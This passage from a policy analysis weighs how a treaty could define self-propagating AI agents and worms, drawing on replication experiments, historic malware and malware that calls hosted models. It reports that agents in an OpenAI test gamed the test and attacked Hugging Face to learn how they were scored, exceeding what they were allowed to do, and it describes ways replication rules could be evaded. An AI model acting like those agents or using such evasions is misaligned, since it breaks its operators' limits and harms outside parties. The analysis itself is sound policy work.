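| Text worms | A message | The receiving agent, following the message | Wherever the victims' agents run their models |

Weights are the easiest component to identify, but a rule based on them leaves out some cases. The rule from the ten-machine example, "software that places a copy of its own model weights on another host", covers Palisade's Qwen agents but not the main Toronto runs, in which the worm spread to 20 hosts on average. It also doesn't cover Claude's first step, because Claude installed another model's weights.

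Deleting "its own" would make the rule cover Claude's first step and Anthropic's imitation devices. But the rule would also cover any agent that installed an open-weight model on a second machine, which is a normal task for a company's coding agent. Zhou and Freeman also point out that a worm could avoid the rule by downloading its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. Machine 2 would then receive the weights from a lawful website, and machine 1 would have sent only the program that requested them.

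A rule about the harness would work better, because some form of harness moved in every experiment except the text worms. However, a harness may be ordinary software. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, two harnesses for coding agents, are open-source. Investigators who found one of them on machine 2 would have found software that developers everywhere have installed.

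The instruction to keep spreading seems to have moved to the new host in nearly every case. The Toronto researchers built it into the harness, Palisade's agents copied it as a prompt, and a text worm is little more than the instruction itself. This suggests defining a copy by its purpose. Anything an agent places on a host would count as a copy if it carried an instruction to spread to further hosts, or if it went on to do so. This definition would include the Qwen agent that Claude installs but exclude a sub-agent instructed to search one machine for contracts.

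This wording would also cover an outbreak that defenders stopped after one step. The rule based on a copy's own later steps would not cover that case, but a prompt on machine 2 ordering an attack on the next host would still show the copy's purpose. An operator could get around this wording by keeping the instruction on a server and having each copy fetch it, so the treaty would have to cover instructions that a copy retrieves as well as those it carries.

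The definition does not specify where the agent's reasoning runs, which suits a drafter worried about scale. A drafter who fears an unstoppable outbreak would want to add a condition on where the reasoning runs, but neither the main Toronto runs nor Anthropic's test on imitation devices would meet that condition.

### The critics

Some critics think these systems are less new than the word "self-replicating" suggests. A business school's head of innovation, quoted in Live Science, described such a system as a worm with a planner attached. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has moved copies of itself around "for decades". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

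The description fits the Toronto worm rather well, since fixed tools did most of the copying and the model planned the attacks. If an AI worm counts as a worm, wording that covers the worms of 1988 and 2017 covers it too, and drafters may not need to define artificial intelligence at all. But the treaty does have to settle whether "the software" includes the planning model, which can run on another machine. Older worms didn't raise this question because they carried everything they needed to attack.

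Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, attacked Anthropic's study more directly. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show the result claimed in its headline. The Dispute Index lists similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

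These are good objections to a claim that rogue AI is about to spread through household devices, but they matter less to the definition. A government that released a worm would also start it and tell it to spread, and an owner who leaves a machine unsecured has not agreed to let a worm in. The strongest point for a drafter, which The Dispute Index includes in its summary of the criticism, is that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If "self" includes that model, what spread across the eight machines was not a complete copy.

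### What a test network cannot show

The success rates don't reliably predict what would happen in a real company. Every host in the Toronto network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, none had security software that might have stopped it, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues chose these conditions to test the model's reasoning, and they say the results do not show whether the worm could find rare weak hosts in a well-defended network. Palisade also planted the flaws in its targets. According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator projects how an outbreak would grow if agents were as effective in the real world as in the tests, but the tests give little reason to think they would be.

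The tests also do not measure whether an agent would spread without being told to, because an experiment whose prompt orders the agent to replicate can show only that it is able to. Agents have, however, attacked outside systems during evaluations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one such case, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

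For a treaty, the most important limit of these experiments is that the researchers knew no person had approved the worm's step to a particular host, because they had launched it themselves and then left it alone. The Toronto team could also inspect every host from outside and compare the results with central logs. Investigators of a real outbreak would have neither advantage, so they might see the same files on the same 20 machines and still be unable to tell whether a model or an operator had chosen each one.

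## Malware spread by central command

Investigators faced this problem long before malware used AI. Much of the best-documented malware falls between a pure worm and directed lateral movement, and analysts' labels do little to show where. In *The Flame*, a 2012 analysis, the Russian security company Kaspersky classified the spying tool Flame as a worm but explained that it copied itself only on command. Symantec wrote in 2011 that another spying tool, Duqu, "does not self-replicate", but described in the same paper how attackers had it copy itself to more computers.

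To tell whether malware was spread by central command, it helps to ask who chose each new host, what sent the code there, and whether the malware would have kept spreading if the operators had lost their servers.

### Worms that needed no instructions

NotPetya first spread through a central distribution system. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018), the attackers compromised the updates of MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, so customers who installed an update also installed the malware. At this stage, the victims were users of MEDoc, and infected computers did not pass the malware to one another.

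Inside each network, NotPetya spread by itself. It stole the logins of people using the infected computer, searched for other computers it could reach, copied itself to them and started the copies. None of the steps that Microsoft (2017) describes required an outside instruction, so the spread would have continued even if the attackers had lost all their servers.

Most of the spread that Microsoft investigated relied on stolen logins rather than exploits. One organisation had patched 97 percent of its computers against the flaws NotPetya exploited, but the malware still infected its whole network. A treaty definition therefore should not require an exploit. Because the logins were stolen, copies moved under the names of real employees, so an administrator's name in a log entry would not prove that a person had chosen the target.

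A definition that depends on how far the attacker meant the software to spread would be risky. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, write that NotPetya was designed to confine its damage to Ukraine, and estimate that it cost about $10 billion worldwide. Microsoft thought it unclear whether the attackers had wanted such a wide impact.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had to spread by itself because the computers that program industrial equipment are often not connected to the internet, so its operators could not count on directing the last steps of the attack. Symantec concluded in 2010 that, for this reason, the operators had built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. Infected computers on the same network also compared versions and replaced the older copy with the newer one, so an update could reach machines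 that had no outside connection.

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers infected before it. From 3,280 samples, Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In that sample, the attackers started about one infection in 1,200, and the others came from the worm copying itself. Besides the cap on infections from each USB drive and the stop date in June 2012, Stuxnet also had built-in limits such as a 21-day window, after which a copy normally stopped infecting USB drives from that computer. People chose these limits, which restricted how long and how fast Stuxnet spread but not which hosts it reached.

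Stuxnet had command servers in Malaysia and Denmark until their web addresses were redirected to cut off the attackers. The worm could still spread without them. In August 2010, Symantec, which tracked infections through traffic to those addresses, stopped seeing new ones in Iran. It thought Iran had probably blocked the connections, not that the worm had stopped spreading.

### Tools that copied themselves on command

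Duqu shared much of Stuxnet's code but collected information instead of sabotaging equipment. After Duqu infected a first computer, its operators sent it a program that recorded keystrokes, which gave them passwords. They surveyed the network and picked targets. On their command, the infected computer copied Duqu to a target through a shared folder and scheduled the copy to run. The new copy received commands through the computer that had infected it, so the operators could reach machines with no internet connection.

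Symantec examined compromised computers to reconstruct how Duqu spread, and stressed that the spreading was not hard-coded but "actively conducted by the attackers". An American government alert, ICS-CERT's *W32.Duqu-Malware (Update E)*, likewise states that Duqu does not "spread on its own". Yet each time Duqu spread, an infected computer sent a complete copy of it, so an investigator who saw only the file transfers could easily mistake it for a worm.

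Without their servers, Duqu's operators could not have chosen any more targets. Duqu also removed itself after 30 days by default, although the operators could send a module to extend this period. Symantec pointed out that if the operators lost control, the infections would eventually disappear.

Flame was much larger, with about 20 modules, and could spread through local networks and USB drives. It did so only when the attackers instructed it to, as Johnson (2012) explains in *W32.Flamer*, a post for Symantec. Kaspersky reported that the operators infected several dozen computers at a time, examined what they had obtained, removed Flame from the uninteresting ones and started another round.

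It is less clear whether the operators chose each host. Kaspersky found that most of Flame's infection routines counted their attacks and stopped at a set maximum. A counter would be of little use if a person ordered every attack separately, so one order may have allowed several attacks on hosts that Flame found automatically. If so, a person started each small outbreak but made no further decisions about it.

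For the same reason, it is unclear how losing the servers would have affected Flame. Copies with spreading switched off would have stayed idle, and Flame had no built-in expiry date to remove them. A copy that already had permission to spread might have kept spreading until its counter ran out.

### Mirai's separate loader

Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, combined its published source code with seven months of measurements. They describe how it infected a new device:

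1. An infected device, or bot, contacted random internet addresses, except for those on a built-in list of exclusions.
2. If another device answered, the bot tried ten logins from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults.
3. If a login worked, the bot sent the device's address and the login to a report server.
4. The report server triggered a separate program, the loader, which logged in, identified the type of device and installed the matching version of the malware.
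5. The newly infected device began its own search while it waited for orders to attack websites.

Mirai grew much as a worm does because every new bot joined the search for devices to infect, although no bot sent a copy of itself to another device. It infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infections initially doubled every 75 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for the worm Code Red and nine for Blaster. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the loader may have been a bottleneck, though the devices' limited computing power and the need to guess passwords could also explain the slower growth. Mirai peaked at about 600,000 bots in November 2016.

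A ban on software that "places a copy of itself on another host" would not cover malware spread by central command. In Webster and Malcolm's scheme, a Mirai bot is Type IV, like a photocopied page, because both the code and part of the copying mechanism come from outside. Broadening "copy" to include any new software that the earlier software installed and that then spread further would not help, because a separate loader installs Mirai. A government could take almost any worm outside such a ban by having a server do the final installation.

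Halstead and Righetti define data-damaging worms partly as malware that "autonomously propagates". That is precise enough for estimating economic losses, but a lawyer would still have to ask whether the loader is part of the malware. Mirai spreads autonomously only if it is, because Mirai's bots find victims but the loader infects them.

Drafters could close this gap by covering software that *causes* its own installation on further hosts, directly or through another automated system. Mirai would meet this test because the loader responded to the bot's report without anyone having to make a decision. The test would exclude a scanner that sent a list of weak machines to a person who then chose which to attack. It would also cover office software that finds new laptops and has a server install it on them, so the treaty would still need a permission test.

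The loader also complicates the test of whether spread continues without the command server. Mirai's command server sent orders to attack websites, a different function from those of the report server and the loader. If the operators had lost only the command server, the bots could have kept finding victims and the loader could have kept infecting them. If they had lost the report server or the loader, new infections would have stopped, and existing ones would have disappeared as owners restarted their devices. The test should therefore be whether spread continues without any of the servers outside the compromised hosts.

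The definition also has to apply to one operation at a time. After Mirai's author released the source code in September 2016, other people built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, so shutting down one group would have left the others running.

### Where the wordings divide the cases

| Case | Who or what chose the next host | What sent the code | Would spread continue without outside servers? |
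|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, first stage | The attackers chose a product, and its users installed the update | MEDoc's update system | No |
| NotPetya, inside networks | Each copy | The infected computer | Yes |
| Stuxnet | The attackers at first, then each copy | The infected computer, often by USB drive | Yes, until its limits took effect |
| Mirai | Each bot, at random | The loader | No |
| Flame | The operators decided when, but perhaps not where | The infected computer | Only where already switched on, up to a maximum |
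| Duqu | The operators | The infected computer | No |

Read literally, a ban on software that "copies itself to another host" would cover Duqu, which spread only to hosts its operators chose, but not Mirai, whose bots selected their own targets. A ban on "spread without a human decision on each host" would cover Mirai but not Duqu. It would also cover the first stage of NotPetya, before any copy had spread from one host to another.

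If a treaty required both conditions, it would cover Stuxnet and the second stage of NotPetya. It would cover Flame only if one order allowed attacks on several hosts. If either condition were enough, the treaty would cover all five, but also a good deal of ordinary espionage.

Drafters who fear an unstoppable outbreak might prefer to ban software that keeps spreading without outside servers. Investigators could test a captured copy in an isolated network, but they would have to set up the test carefully. Stuxnet would not spread on a computer whose clock was past June 2012, and Flame would not spread if its spreading functions were off.

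An outbreak can do great damage before anyone stops it. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti still put the damage at about $1 billion. An operator could also avoid the ban by making a worm stop whenever it lost contact with a server. A drafter who worries mainly about losing control might welcome this, since it would give governments a reason to build worms that someone can switch off.

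### A spreading function that is switched off

The drafters have to choose between banning software *capable* of self-propagation and banning only the *use* of self-propagation, because operators can switch the spreading functions of malware such as Flame on or off at any time without changing the code. If investigators found Flame on a ministry's computer with all of those functions switched off, whoever put it there would have broken the first ban but not the second.

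A ban on capability is easier to enforce in one respect, because investigators can examine the code without knowing what the operators ordered. Kaspersky found two modules for infecting USB drives that it had never seen running, possibly because Flame's settings disabled them. But investigators can have trouble deciding whether a function is complete. Kaspersky's samples of one module contained the names of the files it used but did not include the file that triggered the infection.

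Flame's operators could also send it new modules after installation. If they kept a spreading module on their own server until they needed it, a copy examined earlier would appear to comply with a ban on self-propagation. A treaty that covered any software able to receive such a module would also cover almost every program that accepts updates. An AI agent may need only a new instruction from its operator, not a new module, to start spreading.

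A capability test would also classify Flame and Duqu differently, even though their operators seem to have used them in much the same way. Flame had built-in spreading functions, whereas Duqu's operators directed its movement themselves. But Kaspersky thought Flame's replication was "operator commanded, like Duqu".

A ban on using self-propagation would treat Flame and Duqu alike as long as the operators chose each host. But a government that found a dormant worm in its power grid would have no grounds for complaint. After an outbreak, investigators would have to show that someone had switched self-propagation on, and the evidence might be gone. Kaspersky's Gostev explains in *Snack Attack* that Flame's settings were easy to change. The operators could also send a module that removed all traces of Flame from a computer.

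A compromise would ban installing software on someone else's host without permission if the software has a working spreading function, even if that function is switched off. This would cover Flame from the day it reached a victim, but not laboratory samples or a company's agents on its own machines. It would also exclude Duqu if "working" meant able to find and infect a new host without further orders. Governments with tools like Flame would have to remove the spreading modules before using the tools. A government accused of failing to do so could still argue that the function did not work because a file was missing.

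## Agents that start other agents on remote machines

An AI agent's closest equivalent to Flame's spreading modules is the ability to start another agent on a different machine. Many commercial agents can already do this, because splitting a job among several agents saves time. A treaty that counted this ability as a working spreading function would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

### How an agent starts a sub-agent

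An agent starts a sub-agent through its harness. The parent agent writes a task, such as searching a machine for every contract that expires next year. The harness then opens a new session, which is a separate run of a model with its own working memory. It gives the session the task, some context, such as notes on what the parent has already found, and a set of permissions, such as a password or access to certain folders. The sub-agent does the work and returns a result.

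A sub-agent often runs with the same provider as its parent. But the parent could instead install a harness on a rented machine, or on a host it has broken into, and that harness could query a hosted model or one stored on the same machine. A drafter therefore has to specify what must be remote. Providers spread sessions across many servers, so a parent and its sub-agent may run on different hosts even when the user only wanted help with a spreadsheet. A ban on "starting an agent on another host" would unintentionally cover that case. A better definition would refer to the machines where the sub-agent's harness runs or its commands take effect.

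Starting a session does not copy the model's weights. The provider's servers already hold them and use them for many sessions at once, so the parent agent only has to send text.

A parent agent that delegates hands over part of its job and waits for the result, whereas one that reproduces hands over the whole job, including the instruction to start more agents of the same kind. It can reproduce without copying any model weights. If the agent on machine 1 sent its full instructions to a new agent on machine 2, which sent them to another new agent on machine 3, the chain would have generations like a computer worm's, even if every agent used the same provider's model.

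### The same mechanism in ordinary work

OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official tool. A model can decide for itself to launch a few sub-agents with this tool and divide the work among them.

METR used many more agents when it investigated the same incident. Its three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to analyse, most of them far too long to read, so they gave the job to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed "large nested trees of sub-agents" and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not choose each sub-agent and could not check all of the work. A ban on agents that start further agents without a human decision on each one would have covered this investigation.

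A high number of agents per person is not a sign of an attack either. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026. Only 17,000 people were behind these accounts, an average of nearly ninety each.

### An espionage campaign with human approvals

Attackers have also used sub-agents to carry out intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that divided attacks into small tasks for Claude sub-agents. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers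 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the organisations to attack and then approved three kinds of step:

- moving from reconnaissance to an actual break-in
- using stolen credentials to move further into a network
- deciding which data to take and keep

These approvals were quick. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

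The 80 to 90 percent figure is of little use for a definition because it doesn't measure how much each human approval covered. A person who did one percent of the work but approved every host would still have made a per-target decision each time. Anthropic is less exact about the scope of the approvals. It states in one place that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and in another that they authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". Claude chose its own targets inside the networks, so one approval probably covered many ordinary hosts. In the terms of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the operators approved something like "the network of company X".

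The attackers may also have used the approvals partly for quality control. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results. With a more reliable model, they might have required fewer approvals.

Claude ran on Anthropic's servers and sent commands through the attackers' own systems, so its use of sub-agents was not a case of agents starting agents on victims' machines. Anthropic describes a hidden user account that Claude created on a victim's system, but does not mention any agent installed there. The campaign was closest to directed lateral movement, with Claude doing most of what a human operator would do at the command server. Anthropic could interrupt the campaign by banning the attackers' accounts, which it did over ten days.

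According to Anthropic, each sub-agent's task looked legitimate by itself because the group presented the tasks as routine technical requests. A treaty that applied its definition to one agent at a time might therefore fail to cover any of them, so the definition would have to apply to the whole operation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone approving any of the steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI later found that tasks no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each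 other.

The agents communicated by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The agents also gave each other work. The agent that set up the board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, handed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

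OpenAI had launched all of these agents for the test. PHASEONE10841 had not started the successor, and the successor had not started the agents it directed, although the arrangement looks like a parent directing its sub-agents. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any agent starting a new agent on an outside machine.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and installed a small control script that regularly collected new commands from them and sent back the results. They used a customer's container (a closed-off compartment in which a server runs a program) at the cloud company Modal as a staging point. They also created new containers in two groups of servers connected to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports no model or harness in any of these places.

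The agents came closer to propagation inside OpenAI, where they replaced a trusted package in the shared store with their own version so that a test machine might load and run it after a restart. That would have resembled the first stage of NotPetya, when customers received the malware through an ordinary update. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute.

#### Is coordination a kind of propagation?

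The number of agents taking part grew so quickly that someone watching only the totals could mistake it for an outbreak. More than 50 were using the message board within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon joined in, by METR's count.

The attack also somewhat resembles a text worm, because agents changed their behaviour after reading messages from other agents. But a text worm spreads because each recipient obeys an instruction to pass it on. METR had its analysis agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents joined because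 the attack seemed useful for their own tasks.

I would not count this recruitment as propagation. The agents that joined were already running on machines where OpenAI had put them, so joining did not bring an agent to any new host. The attack did reach new hosts, and a treaty could count that as propagation by including any spread of an agent's *activity*. That definition would also cover an agent that logged in to a second machine and read one file, so "propagation" would mean little more than intrusion.

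A ban on self-propagation that leaves out coordination between agents would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI calls the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Governments that want to prevent such a crisis could write a separate rule on autonomous attacks.

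Schneier also asks how the case differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, because he wants to know why nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The two cases may be quite similar as grounds for prosecution, but they differ in whether the software self-propagated, because the Morris worm copied itself to each new host and OpenAI's agents did not.

Hugging Face, the victim, could not easily have seen which agents had started which others. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Its later timeline, which Schneier quotes, reconstructs about 17,600 actions and refers throughout to "the agent", although hundreds of agents had taken part.

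### Consent, onward starting and survival

A treaty could use three tests to separate the sub-agents it should ban from those it should allow: whether the new agent runs on a machine without the owner's consent, whether it can start further agents, and whether it keeps running after the agent that started it stops.

| Case | New agent on a machine without the owner's consent | New agent can start others | New agent outlives its parent |
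|---|---|---|---|
| Software company's overnight tests | No | If the company allows it | If the company allows it |
| METR's analysis agents | No | Yes | Not reported |
| 2025 espionage campaign | None reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attack on Hugging Face | None reported | No new agents reported | No new agents reported |
| Ten machines, remote sub-agents | Yes | No | No, they need the model on machine 1 |
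| Ten machines, self-copying code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Consent** would protect METR's investigation as well as the overnight tests, but the drafters must decide whose consent counts. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers got Claude to help by pretending to work for security companies, so Anthropic had not knowingly agreed to run the attack on its servers. If a provider counted as the owner of the machine, anyone who broke its terms of service while using sub-agents might be in breach of the treaty. Only the consent of those who own the machines that receive the harness or commands should count.

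A definition also has to separate consent to run an agent from consent to what the agent does. OpenAI had agreed to run every agent in the July incident, but not to let them take over parts of its research systems. A consent test cannot identify spreading, because an intruder who installs one agent on one stolen laptop fails it even though the agent has not spread.

**Onward starting** is closer to what people mean by a worm. It excludes the contract-searching sub-agents in the ten-machine example, but by itself it would cover METR's nested trees, so a treaty would have to combine it with consent.

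An operator could avoid a literal version of this test by having each sub-agent report the next vulnerable machine to the parent, which would then start a new agent there. Mirai used its loader in the same way. The wording suggested for Mirai, which covers software that *causes* its own installation, would include this method and still exclude the contract-searching sub-agents.

**Survival** matters most to a drafter who fears an outbreak that nobody can stop. If the sub-agents in the ten-machine example used a hosted model instead of the one on machine 1, they could keep running without their parent until the provider closed the account.

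However, "parent" is a poor reference point. A parent may be a session that lasts ten minutes, and many harmless sub-agents finish their work after their parent session has closed. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers' system recorded its progress, so it could resume an attack days later with new sessions. The test suggested for Mirai, whether the activity continues without any servers outside the compromised hosts, would work better.

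An attack can continue even if no particular agent survives. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. OpenAI points out that the later agents didn't need a program that had kept running since the first attack. A survival test that considered only running agents would have missed the connection between the two groups.

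### Whether a ban should include remote sub-agents

The strongest argument for including them is that the owners of the ten machines suffer the same damage either way. One parent could start agents on thousands of hosts without a person choosing any of them, and a government could comply with a ban on worms by keeping the parent in one place. Speed adds to the danger. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours. If a sub-agent has the tools to break into other machines, a single new instruction from its parent could also turn it into a worm.

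However, a sub-agent that cannot spread is a more capable version of the remote-control tools that intelligence services already use. As those services adopt AI, a ban on placing sub-agents on foreign machines would come to prohibit much of their espionage, so the governments with the most capable agents would be the least likely to sign. The ban would also cover attacks that are relatively easy to stop, since defenders who find the parent agent can cut off all the sub-agents that depend on it.

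The case against banning sub-agents seems stronger to me when they neither start further agents nor cause others to do so. Banning this kind would lose the treaty a lot of support and do little about outbreaks. The case is weaker for sub-agents that find the next host for their parent, because together they spread like a worm even though the parent never moves. If the ban leaves out the simpler kind, one parent could still place agents on a thousand hosts, so a drafter worried about scale would need a separate limit on the number of hosts that one operation can reach without their owners' consent.

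## Malware that calls hosted models

The remote sub-agents in the ten-machine example stop working when defenders disconnect machine 1. Malware that calls a hosted model has a similar weakness, but it depends on a machine outside the network, owned by a company that may not know it is helping an intruder.

The attacker puts a text prompt in a small program, usually with a key that identifies a customer's account to the model's provider. On the victim's machine, the program sends the prompt to the model and runs whatever commands or code come back. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes an early demonstration by the security company HYAS, in which a program that recorded keystrokes used ChatGPT to write some of its functions while it ran. The paper treats dependence on a remote service as a limitation of that design.

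### The programs found so far

In July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, described the first known real attack using malware that calls a hosted model, in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers used a compromised email account to send government bodies a file posing as a ministry document, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services, as SSSCIP, Ukraine's state cybersecurity service, reports in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*.

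The malware LameHug sent its prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through a service run by Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, reproduces two of the prompts. One asked for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and the other for commands to copy the user's documents into one folder. LameHug ran the commands it received without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. It reached its victims by email, and the model did not choose them.

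PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, used Google's Gemini model to disguise itself. One version regularly requested code from Gemini that would evade antivirus software, but its developer had disabled the function for installing it. Another version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, keeping its API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. Each rewrite would be an evolved copy in Cohen's sense, but it would still be on the same host.

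Google also reports that PROMPTFLUX "attempts to spread" by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. But Google judged that it could not yet compromise a network or device, and describes nothing that would start the copy on a second computer, so someone might have to open the file. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to building worms like WannaCry and NotPetya is the need for exploits that work without user action, and Google reports no such exploit in PROMPTFLUX. A treaty would need to state whether a worm that relies on victims to open it counts as self-propagating. Such a worm probably should count, because a victim who opens a file by mistake has not directed an attack.

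PromptLock is ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) identifies it as a university research prototype called Ransomware 3.0. It carried prompts instead of finished attack code, and a model wrote scripts to suit each victim's machine. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prototype used two open-weight models that ran locally but needed server-class hardware. It therefore did not need a commercial provider, but few victims' computers could have run the models.

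Reports from 2026 add three programs:

- **HONESTCUE** asks Gemini to write the code for its second stage, which downloads and runs another piece of malware. It runs Gemini's code in memory without saving it to disk, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).
- **PROMPTSPY** is a backdoor for Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to make, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).
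- **SANDWORM_MODE** is a worm connected with npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. SecurityWeek writes that it calls a model on the infected machine to disguise its code. But the security company Socket found this function fully disabled in the samples it observed, as SC Media reports.

Of these three, only SANDWORM_MODE has a reported spreading function, and the samples Socket observed did not use a model. PROMPTFLUX is therefore the only program described here that both calls a model and tries to spread. Google thought it was still in development.

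### Calling a model and spreading are separate

| | Calls a model while running | Does not call a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads or tries to | PROMPTFLUX | NotPetya, WannaCry, the observed samples of SANDWORM_MODE |
| No reported spreading | LameHug, PromptLock, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY | CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM |

Attackers linked to Russia used CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM against Ukrainian organisations. Both programs contain harmless filler code that a language model probably wrote in advance. LONGSTREAM, for example, has 32 instructions to check the computer's daylight saving setting. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls both programs "AI-enabled malware", although neither is reported to use a model while it runs. A treaty that used this phrase could cover any malware whose author had help from a chatbot.

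Even a program that does both may not need the model to spread. The only reported use of Gemini in PROMPTFLUX was to disguise the code, so the program could presumably have kept copying itself after Google cut off its key. In the ten-machine example, by contrast, the program gets each target and the method from the model, so it can't spread without the model. Drafters who want to exempt malware that a provider can switch off should therefore ask whether the malware needs the model to spread.

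### Part of the malware, tool or operator

LameHug's model, Qwen, looks most like a tool. The attackers described both jobs in advance, and Qwen turned the descriptions into Windows commands, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. HONESTCUE is similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that HONESTCUE's prompt is not malicious in itself and probably would not look malicious to anyone who saw it without the malware.

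PROMPTSPY leaves much more to the model. Gemini interprets the screen and selects what to press, which a person with remote control of the phone would otherwise do, but a separate part of the malware supplies the goal.

Some security specialists describe the model in terms that suggest an operator. Google has written that such malware can take commands from AI models instead of traditional command servers. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, lists LameHug's queries under command and control in *LAMEHUG* (2026). These descriptions make sense for defenders, who look for instructions arriving from outside the network.

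In a treaty, the same description would create a large loophole. If a model could count as an "outside operator", the small program in the ten-machine example would receive every step from an operator. Its spread would count as directed lateral movement and escape the ban, even though no person had chosen any of the machines. A treaty should therefore define an operator as a person or an organisation acting through people.

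The disconnection test suggested for "functionally integrated" weapons is a better way to decide whether the model is part of the malware. LameHug has no commands to run without Qwen, so Qwen is part of the system that steals documents. A ban on self-propagation covers only spreading, so the model in the ten-machine example would count as part of what spreads, but Gemini in PROMPTFLUX would not.

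If the definition counted the hosted model as part of the agent, a defendant could argue that machine 2 never received a complete copy. Drafters can avoid this by specifying what counts as the agent separately for each condition. The program and the model together would have to carry out the step to machine 2, but only the program, with its instruction to spread, would have to arrive there. This would cover malware that calls a hosted model and still exclude a remote-control tool that a person directs.

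The treaty should also state that a provider is not in breach merely because its model is part of the system. Hugging Face's service answered LameHug's requests, but Hugging Face did not launch the attack, and the attackers had probably stolen the keys they used.

Malware can connect to an AI company's servers without using a model. In July 2025 Microsoft found SesameOp, a backdoor that fetched commands left for it on an OpenAI service. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that the account behind it had not used any of OpenAI's models. SesameOp was ordinary central command through an AI company's servers, so a definition based on "communication with an AI service" would misclassify it.

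### What a provider can stop

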